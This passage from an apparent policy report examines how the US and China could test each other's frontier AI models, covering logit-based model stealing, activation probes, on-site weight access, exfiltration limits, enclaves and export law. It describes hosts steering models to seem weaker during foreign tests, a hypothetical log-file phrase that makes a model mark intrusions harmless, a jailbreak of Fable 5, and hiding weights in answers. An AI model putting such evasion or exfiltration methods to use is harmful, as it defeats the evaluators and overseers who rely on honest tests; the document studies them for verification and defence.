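| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
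| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences, such as refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. They also showed that a provider can pad the hidden vector with random numbers so that the model looks wider than it is. A dishonest host could pad a small model this way, so a visiting evaluator could not rely on width to confirm which model it was testing.

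The attack does not extend below the last layer. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) found that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below a toy model's last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could recover them. Adding noise to the logits made the recovered output matrix less accurate but did not hide the model's width.

### What rivals would learn from each other

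A visitor who can see a model's activations can read its width from the length of the activation vector, without the rank calculation, and can count its layers. Width is a rough guide to a model's size. Carlini and colleagues list a width of 4,096 for Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and 8,192 for the one with 65 billion. A company that keeps its architecture secret would not want to reveal these details, but a competitor could not build the model from them.

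A model's internals give less direct evidence of training choices. Heidari and colleagues compared checkpoints of the Olmo3 models, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The direction that separated tests from real use changed during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. A visiting evaluator with a model's checkpoints could trace other traits to a training stage in the same way.

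Log-probabilities can also give clues to the training data. Tlaie and Farrell describe membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular document, for example by checking whether it assigns the text an unusually high probability. American evaluators could run such a test on a Chinese model with passages written by Claude to look for evidence that the model was distilled from Claude. A Chinese company would therefore have a reason to refuse, even if it had nothing else to hide.

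The visitor might use what it learned about the model's internals to improve its own models. A direction found in one model usually won't work in another, but the visitor may be able to reuse the method, including which prompts make a good probe. The gain is probably modest, since Anthropic already publishes much of its method in system cards.

What the host learns depends on who calculates the probe's score. If the visitor sends its direction v to the host, the host can score its own prompts against v and work out from the highest-scoring ones which concept the visitor is looking for. If the host sends the activations to the visitor instead, the visitor keeps its concept secret, but the host reveals more of its model's internal state.

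Access to internals gives evaluators only limited help in checking whether they are testing the real model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Anthropic at first planned to steer Fable 5 on some requests about developing frontier models without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after protests. A host could use the same technique to make a model seem weaker during a foreign test. Evaluators might detect the steering from activations in the layers on either side of it, but those activations come from the host's servers, and the host could alter them too.

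### Narrower forms of access

A host could return log-probabilities only for the four answer letters of a multiple-choice test. The evaluator would keep the more precise score, but vectors of four numbers have a rank of at most 4, so they could not reveal a model width in the thousands. This form gives the host the most protection for the least loss, but it works only for tests with fixed answers, so the evaluator would lose the probabilities of free-text answers, including rare and dangerous ones.

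The two governments could also agree on a set of probes for the host to run. The visitor would receive the scores but not the activations. It could not follow up a surprising result with a new probe, and the host, knowing the probes in advance, could train its model to score well on them. The visitor would also have to trust the host to report the scores accurately unless trusted hardware could confirm the calculation.

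Summary statistics, such as the average probe score on a batch of tests, would expose even less of the model, but they can mislead. In the Olmo3 models, probes separated tests from real use better after supervised fine-tuning, and the models also mentioned tests more often. An evaluator who saw only these averages would have concluded that the two measures agreed, but they were almost unrelated on individual prompts. Averages would also hide the few conversations in which a model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

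Alternatively, the host could do the steering, moving the model away from test recognition while the visitor questions it as usual. The visitor would see only text, and could compare capability scores with and without steering. To tell a real effect from general disturbance, it would also need scores from steering in irrelevant directions, as in Anthropic's trials. But a host that wanted to hide a capability could steer too weakly to affect the scores, and the visitor could not easily distinguish that from a model with no hidden capability.

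## Access to the weights on the owner's premises

A visitor who examines a model through an interface sees only what the host's servers return, so the host could secretly steer the model or report false activations. Working at the machine that holds the weights makes this deception harder, but it also puts the visitor within reach of the weights, which the host most wants to protect.

### Who controls the machines

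"Access to the weights" can mean three arrangements with very different risks.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | Main risk to the host | Main risk to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host hands over a copy | The visitor | The visitor can use, alter or pass on the model for good | The copy may not be the deployed model |
| Visitors work on the host's isolated machines | The host | Visitors smuggle out weights or learn the company's methods | The host records the tests or tampers with the machines |
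| The model goes to a joint or neutral facility | Both governments, or a third party | The weights leave the company's own guards and network | The host may send a weaker model |

A host cannot take back a copy of the weights. It could ask the visitor to promise to delete the copy, but it could not check that the visitor had done so. Rivals can therefore probably rule out giving each other copies of closed models.

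Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a "mutually trusted data center", which both sides believe is very unlikely to leak. They think having inspectors work there may suit tests that require fine-tuning a model or access to its internals, but they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need to be built. Such clusters could be enough for testing, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

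### What visitors can do at the machine

In practice, an interface limits visitors to the kinds of operations that the host has thought of and approved, although one that ran any program they sent would allow almost everything except copying the weights. At the machine, visitors can load the weights with their own software, so they know that the host isn't applying a filter or steering vector. They can change a single weight, remove a layer, or subtract one checkpoint from another to see what safety training altered. They can also fine-tune the model on data that the host has not screened.

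Tlaie and Farrell list circuit tracing, which identifies groups of components that together perform a function, among the methods that need the deepest access. Working directly with the weights also saves time, because the team can follow up an odd result with a new experiment within hours.

The strictest security rules would take away much of this freedom. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts rules for Security Level 5, which should plausibly withstand the most capable states. The assumed attack is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft bans interactive coding near the weights and requires companies to test and sign all code before it runs there. A visiting team under these rules would have to submit each experiment for approval, much as it would through an interface. The host could instead load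 the weights onto a separate machine for the visit and wipe it afterwards. The visitors could then improvise, but the host would have to rely more on walls, guards and the lack of a network connection.

### How long a theft would take

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. The time to send it out of a building is its size divided by the speed of the connection.

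| Outgoing speed | Time to send 8 trillion bits |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 1 kilobit a second | About 250 years |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. A host should therefore set its limit with a wide margin.

Limiting outgoing data works against any method of theft over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. They warn that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

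That condition is easier to meet in a test than in a commercial service with millions of customers. A 300-page report in plain text is about 1 megabyte and would take just over two hours to send at 1 kilobit a second. At that speed, the visitors could send at most about 227 megabytes in three weeks of continuous transmission, or 0.02 per cent of the uncompressed model.

A company whose model also serves customers cannot set such a low limit, and a thief who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. To detect this, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed that a separate trusted machine repeat the model's calculation with the same random seed and measure how plausible each word of the answer was. A thief who hides data in an answer has to choose some implausible words. In their example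 of a 1-terabyte model, the check increased the time needed to steal the weights from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading closed models.

These limits do little to protect secrets short enough to memorize. A description of a model's architecture fits on a page, and a useful account of how the company trained it might fit on ten. The host can keep training code and research notes out of the building and choose a liaison officer who never worked on training. But visitors who load the weights with their own software have to know the architecture, so the host must treat it as disclosed.

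### Searching visitors and their equipment

A limit on network traffic won't stop a visitor from taking the weights if they can plug in a memory card, since a card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

The SL5 draft sets rules for a company's own staff and suppliers, but many of them would suit foreign visitors. The rooms have no windows, and people enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside, and metal enclosures around the computers block radio signals that could carry data. An escort must stay with anyone who lacks the highest clearance and log everything they do. A foreign government's employee would never get that clearance, so an escort would watch the whole test.

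The visitors have to regard the escort as a spy, because someone who stands behind an evaluator for three weeks learns which questions the team asks and which answers worry it. The two sides could agree that escorts may watch the visitors' hands and the machine's ports, but not the screen. The host would then need another way to stop visitors from displaying weights on the screen and memorising them, though this threat is tiny because even a very patient person can memorise only a few thousand numbers.

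Equipment is harder because the host will suspect hidden storage or malicious software in any computers the visitors bring, while the visitors will suspect that the host's machines record the tests or falsify the results. The governments could buy a batch of identical machines from an ordinary shop, let the visitors choose some at random to use, and let both sides take others apart. No device that stores data should leave the facility afterwards. Both teams could watch a shredder destroy the drives, which would protect both the host's weights and the visitors' questions.

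### Is this the model the host deploys?

Searching the visitors, however thoroughly, doesn't stop the host from showing them the wrong model. To guard against that, both sides can use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

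Before the visit, the host hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and gives the visitors the hash. The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, but it commits the host to one exact file. At the facility, the visitors compute the hash themselves and compare it with the one they were given. If the two match, the host has not swapped the file since then. The host could still have committed to a weak model, so the visitors also need evidence of which file runs on the servers that customers or government offices use.

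The visitors could get that evidence by adapting the check for hidden data. They would put questions to the deployed model, and the host would disclose the random seeds used for the answers. A trusted machine holding the committed weights would then repeat the calculation. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this kind of check can detect within 300 tokens of output that a provider has compressed its model to 4 bits per weight. It should detect a different model even more easily. But the check needs answers from real use, which a host would be unlikely to supply for a model that only its military or its own researchers can reach.

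Legitimate changes to a model also break the hash match. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often alter a model between outside testing and release, and even a small round of fine-tuning changes the whole hash. They suggest keeping a secure record of every version, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The governments would have to decide how large a change calls for a new test. Even a small change can be harmful, since a few steps of fine-tuning can restore an ability that the host had suppressed.

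### Attestation and secure enclaves

Attestation lets a chip give evidence of what it is running. It usually relies on a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read what is inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the basic exchange, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended it to safety tests. Put together, a test would run like this:

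1. The enclave starts up, and the chip hashes the software it has loaded. This hash is the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which never leaves it and which alone can decrypt the message.
3. The visitor sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. Because the reply has to include it, the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
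4. The chip signs the measurement, the public key and the nonce with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
5. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's records, and compare the measurement with the hash of software they have already inspected.
6. The host encrypts its weights with the public key and sends them in. The visitor does the same with its test questions and scoring program.
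7. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement ties that result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program.

If the enclave works, it hides the weights from the visitor and the test questions from the host. The visitor could then include secret material in the questions, and the host could not train its model on them.

The same method can be used to check that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The servers that run the model for users would also be enclaves, and would load only weights whose hash matched the tested file. Each user, or an inspector posing as one, could ask for a signed statement that the server was running those weights.

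Attestation covers only the machines that take part. The host could run a stronger model in a data centre it never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for undeclared computing and checking declared use as separate tasks. Scher and Thiergart say intelligence services might notice a powerful model from its effects on the economy, but think that models used for cyber operations or AI research would be hard to spot. Those are among the models a rival would most like to test.

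### Why a rival might not trust the chip

This procedure depends on the secrecy of the key inside the chip, because anyone who had the key could sign a false statement about any model. To trust a statement signed by an Nvidia chip in California, a Chinese institute has to believe that Nvidia, an American company, kept no copy of the key and that no American agency obtained one.

American evaluators in Shanghai, by contrast, might trust the chip's maker, but they would worry that the host could open the chip, probe it and try to extract the key. Thiergart and colleagues write that the makers of AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attack. They add that the memory protection of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate enclave in the computer's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that enclave can bypass the protection. Researchers have designed an enclave for the Ascend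 chips of China's Huawei that doesn't rely on the main processor, but American officials would trust Huawei no more than Chinese officials trust Nvidia.

One possible answer is to run the test twice, on chips from each country. Schnabl and colleagues observe that this makes the result more trustworthy and the secrets less safe. Suppose each kind of chip has an independent probability q of being compromised. A forger has to break both to make the results agree, but a spy has to break only one:

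chance of a forged result = q²

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)²

If q is 10 per cent, running a test on both kinds of chip lowers the chance of a forged result to 1 per cent but raises the chance of a leak to 19 per cent. This makes sense when the questions are not secret and the host could tolerate losing the weights. For an unreleased American model and classified questions about pathogens, the added risk of a leak would outweigh the benefit.

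Baker and colleagues propose open chip designs that both sides can examine, and scans of finished chips to confirm that the factory followed the design. They also describe separate devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between AI chips and check it against what the host had declared. These devices would be easier to inspect than a modern AI chip, and some versions could be added to existing machines. Most of this equipment does not exist yet.

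Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust hardware. Such a proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. But for a model the size of Llama 2, from 2023, Rinberg and colleagues put the time needed at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, proving a 1,000-token answer would take more than a day.

### What the prototypes cost

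OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used enclaves for AI evaluation in 2023. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues built a more general prototype on Amazon's cloud. They ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

| | Enclave | Ordinary AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
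| Correct answers on a general-knowledge exam | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Most of the extra cost came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, because Amazon's enclaves did not support AI chips. The lower score came largely from compressing the model to 4 bits per weight to fit the enclave's memory. Schnabl and colleagues expect that running the test on suitable AI chips would cost perhaps five times as much as running it normally, which a government could easily afford for an important test.

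Speed would matter more, because at 1.84 tokens a second, a single 10,000-token record of an agent at work takes an hour and a half. Model size is another obstacle, because the largest models need many chips, and in 2025 the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from a single chip may give auditors too little information about such a model.

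The prototype also runs only a test that the visitor has fixed in advance, and it releases only the overall result, so visitors cannot follow up on a strange answer. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could support fine-tuning and work on the model's internals, but the two sides would have to agree on which code may run and what information may leave. Giving visitors more freedom also gives them more ways to carry the host's secrets out in their results.

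Companies are starting to use the technology to protect their customers' privacy. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing a service in which prompts stay encrypted until they reach an enclave, and that Anthropic has published a paper on the idea. Miller also reports that a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who used those secrets. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. The leak may have occurred outside an enclave, since prompts pass through other software on the way. A state that sent its test questions through such a service would be relying on that software too.

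### What has changed since 2025

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred but "currently unfeasible" format. They preferred it because the owner keeps full control over access to the weights. They considered it unfeasible because no agency inspects AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and because states would see foreign evaluators as intruders and potential spies. As interim measures, they recommended remote tests with technical protections, and visits by foreign evaluators where a company agreed.

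Outside scrutiny has since become more normal within the United States. American AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies would gain practice in hosting outsiders, but an auditor they choose and pay is a much smaller threat than a rival state's institute.

Security planning has also advanced, though most of it has not been put into practice. The group behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, but the draft questions whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A company that cannot yet rule out spies among its own employees will be reluctant to invite in people it knows work for a foreign state.

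The clearest progress is in discussion between the United States and China. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group from both countries and Europe, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. They divide the options into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and suggest that the countries develop the tools together so that both can trust them. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that confirming a model's identity with enclaves was one to four years away, and warned that flaws in existing chips could add years.

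Tlaie and Farrell's judgement therefore still holds for the strongest closed models. No agency has the authority to inspect them, and there is no available chip that both governments trust. But the two countries could already rehearse a visit with an open-weight model. The visitors would go through the searches, check the hash, run their tests and negotiate the release of a report. Theft would not be a risk, because the weights are already public. A rehearsal would show how long the procedure takes and where the two teams disagree. Baker and colleagues list such pilots among the steps that verification needs.

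### What may leave the room

The visitors' report is the one thing that has to leave the facility. The host will want to read it first, because it might contain details of the architecture or a method for defeating the safeguards. But a host allowed to delete anything could also remove unfavorable findings, so a reasonable rule would let it remove technical details but not change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for company audits, with a full report for the company's leaders and a redacted one for outsiders.

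*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that would confirm that a model met an agreed standard without revealing its exact scores. This suits a treaty with a clear limit, but it would frustrate evaluators who want to know how close the model came to that limit and whether the next one is likely to exceed it.

The hardest case is a flaw that the host's rivals could use. Suppose a Chinese team is examining an American model at its owner's facility, and US agencies use the same model to sort warnings of attacks on their networks. The team finds that a short phrase in a log file makes the model mark an intrusion as harmless.

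The team should tell the company and the American government about the phrase the same day, since any delay leaves their networks exposed. The dispute is over what the team may tell Beijing. If it shares the phrase, Chinese hackers could use it to evade the alarm. But if it may tell Beijing nothing, China will have sent its best evaluators to repair American defences without learning whether the model is safe for anyone else.

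The two sides might agree that evaluators will report only a grade of "no concern", "minor", "serious" or "critical". That grade would carry just 2 bits of information, far below any limit on outgoing data, but it could still be very useful to a rival. A Chinese intelligence agency that learned the grade was "critical" would know that a search for the flaw was likely to succeed, and it might have the public version of the model to search.

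The agreement could also delay disclosure of the details. The team would write its full report inside the facility and take home only the hash. The report would stay in a safe that needs a key from each side. After 90 days, a common deadline for fixing software flaws before researchers publish them, both governments would open the safe and use the hash to check that nobody had changed the report. The team could test the repair on a second visit. Repairing a model may take longer than patching a program, though, because training the model to ignore one phrase might leave it vulnerable to a similar one.

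A search can't stop an evaluator from remembering the phrase, so the United States would have to assume that Beijing knew it by the time the team got home, whatever the agreement said. The agencies should stop relying on the model for that task before the team leaves. If the team must report findings as they arise and can't run new tests in its last week, the host has at least seven days to act.

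Scher and Thiergart mention that a jointly built "evaluations bot" that both sides trust could do the testing instead of people. It could send the phrase to the Americans in encrypted form and only the grade to the Chinese. Both governments would first have to be convinced that the bot contained no hidden instructions, which is the same problem they have with the model.

Some findings should go to both governments at once. If a flaw could make a military system mistake a test for an attack, delaying the warning would endanger China as well. The incident channel agreed in September is the natural route for such a warning. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The governments should define these exceptions before the first visit, because a host that has just learned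 of a weakness in its defences will be inclined to call everything secret.

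## US export controls on models and on access to them

US export law may prohibit an American company from letting a Chinese evaluator into its test room, even if the room is secure. Under that law, showing controlled information to a foreigner in California can count as sending it abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order applying that idea to ordinary use of two AI models, then withdrew it after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. A company that wanted to host a Chinese institute would therefore face two readings of the law. The older one does not restrict most remote use of a model. The newer one is much broader, and the department could revive it with a letter.

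### What counts as an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly concern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Lawyers call anything the rules cover an "item subject to the EAR". Exporting such an item doesn't always require a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transfer. Items that aren't on BIS's list of controlled items can usually go abroad without a licence unless the rules restrict the country, the recipient or the use.

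"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the plans for a machine. Published information is exempt.

The simplest export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export. This "deemed export" is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in Boston shows a visiting Chinese colleague the plans for a controlled machine, she has exported them to China. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read.

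Whether a model test counts as an export depends largely on the word "release". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a foreigner in the United States can operate a controlled item without a licence, but may need one to receive its technology or source code. The guidance also counts foreign governments and their agencies as foreign persons, so a Chinese state institute is a foreign person regardless of whom it sends.

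BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and normally stays private. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

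### The position before June 2026

BIS told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. The opinions are still on the bureau's website and companies rely on them widely, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 BIS added that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that potential access alone does not release it.

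By this reasoning, querying a model through an API is not an export, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the control list for the first time, but did not cover queries to a model that stayed on American servers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found no indication of its form or timing. Without the rule, weights have no entry of their own on the list.

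### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary.

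On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

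The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was § 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

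Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order made no exception for allies or safety testing. It shut out AI safety institutes outside the United States, and Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos only days earlier, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

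On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter expressly covered deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

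Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but it changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. If it can sort users by nationality next time, it might be able to exclude foreigners without shutting the model down. A similar order would then disrupt American customers less, which would make it easier for the government to issue.

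### The dispute over the order

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

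Kessler's answer gives both sides a reason to be wary of an exchange. Chinese companies would have evidence that Commerce treats CAISI's assessments as relevant to export controls. American companies would remember that the order followed an outside tester's report of a jailbreak. If a Chinese team found another jailbreak, Washington might restrict the model for all foreigners while the company fixed the problem.

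Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities found through it were minor and already known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that recalling models for such findings would halt almost all new releases. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also write the demonstration exploit.

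If these results are right, keeping Chinese spies from using Fable 5 for those tasks would have achieved little. The results don't rule out the larger danger that someone might find a broader bypass and reach the abilities Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome.

Lawyers doubted that the order was legal, even if the danger was real. Their main objection was that a user who receives an answer learns nothing about how to build the model, so the company has released no technology. Commerce could reply that users can distil the model from its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, from which a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of distillation seems a poor reason to include API access.

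The two legal grounds also fitted the order poorly. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown adds that the letter identified no controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on such a link.

One possible defence for Anthropic was that the EAR exempts widely distributed software. This is hard to reconcile with the main objection, that users never received the model, because the defence requires Anthropic to have already distributed it to them.

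A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that no statute authorised the restriction, and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. It also relied on the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from some controls. This argument was weaker because the amendment limits the president's emergency economic powers, and the order relied on a different statute. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

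### The law in December 2026

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill weakens the department's case for the June order, since the House would hardly have needed to give BIS a power it already had. If the bill passed, BIS could treat an API query from Beijing much like a shipment to Beijing. BIS would still have to establish that the model was a controlled item, by listing it or using another power. Lawmakers see a similar gap for chips. The Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June, responds to Chinese customers renting American chips they cannot buy, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would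 let cloud companies report suspected misuse but would not make the rental an export.

Commerce does not appear to have published a general rule on models or weights since June. The government relies instead on the voluntary framework for testing new models, which *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls voluntary "in name only". Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the framework. The June order therefore still influences companies, though it is no longer in force.

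### Which levels would need a licence

The table applies both readings to a Chinese civilian institute testing a closed American model. The last column assumes that Commerce has sent a new letter like the one it sent on 12 June, because without one the broad reading imposes no licence requirement on any particular model.

| Level of access | Older reading | June 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| API queries | No licence for the access, though some answers might need one | Licence |
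| Fine-tuning through an interface | Probably the same as for API queries | Licence |
| Internals | Perhaps a release, but probably no licence while the technology is unlisted | Licence |
| Weights on US soil | Probably a deemed export, but probably no licence while weights are unlisted | Licence |

Fine-tuning resembles the cloud services in BIS's advisory opinions, because the weights stay on the company's servers. But BIS wrote those opinions long before anyone fine-tuned large language models this way, so a careful company would ask for a new one.

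Whether access to internals counts as a release depends on what the visitors see. A probe's score on a prompt reveals almost nothing about how to build the model, but full logits or activations can reveal parts of its design and even some of its weights. Narrower access, such as probabilities for four answer letters, would therefore make a release less likely and also protect the company's secrets.

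Access to weights is the clearest case. Rozenshtein describes weights as the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. A company could object that weights are more like object code, because a computer runs them and people can't read them, so showing them to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. That argument wouldn't help if the company sent a copy to China, which would be an actual transmission.

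Under the older reading, a Chinese civilian institute might lawfully examine an American model's weights in California without a licence, because weights are not on the control list. This results from the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, though the administration probably did not intend it. Companies would be unwise to rely on it, because BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter the same day.

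The design of the test could also affect whether the company needs export permission. Visitors who run a test inside a secure enclave use the weights without inspecting them, so the company has a good argument that it released nothing. If it gave them a password or decryption key that exposed the weights, it would need the same permission as for exporting the weights directly.

### When a dangerous answer is an export

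Even if using a model is not an export, one of its answers might be. If a model explains how to build a controlled missile part, that information can be as sensitive as a blueprint. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers and that the company running the model is the exporter. The company could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering.

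The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on defence exports to test whether public AI models would produce controlled defence data. It asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how much the answers would help a weapons programme.

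A dangerous-capability evaluation would make the problem worse, because it tries to produce answers that contain controlled information, often from a model without safeguards. Suppose a Chinese institute asks an American model 1,000 questions about growing pathogens. Most answers repeat published material and are exempt, but 20 contain new advice on a controlled process. If the company sends those 20 answers to Beijing, it may have made 20 illegal exports. It could not easily have picked them out in advance, since classifying one technical answer can take an expert hours. The legal risk is greatest when the model has the dangerous capability being tested, because otherwise its answers would contain nothing controlled.

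The two governments could reduce the risk by letting American staff or an enclave grade the answers and giving the Chinese team only the scores. But the team would have to trust the graders or hand over its scoring program. Questions with published answers would avoid the problem, though they test memory better than the ability to solve new problems.

The same law would apply to American evaluators testing Chinese models. If they typed controlled technical details into a prompt on a server in Shanghai, they would be sending those details to China, so they would need permission from the US government first.

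### What the military-intelligence rules add

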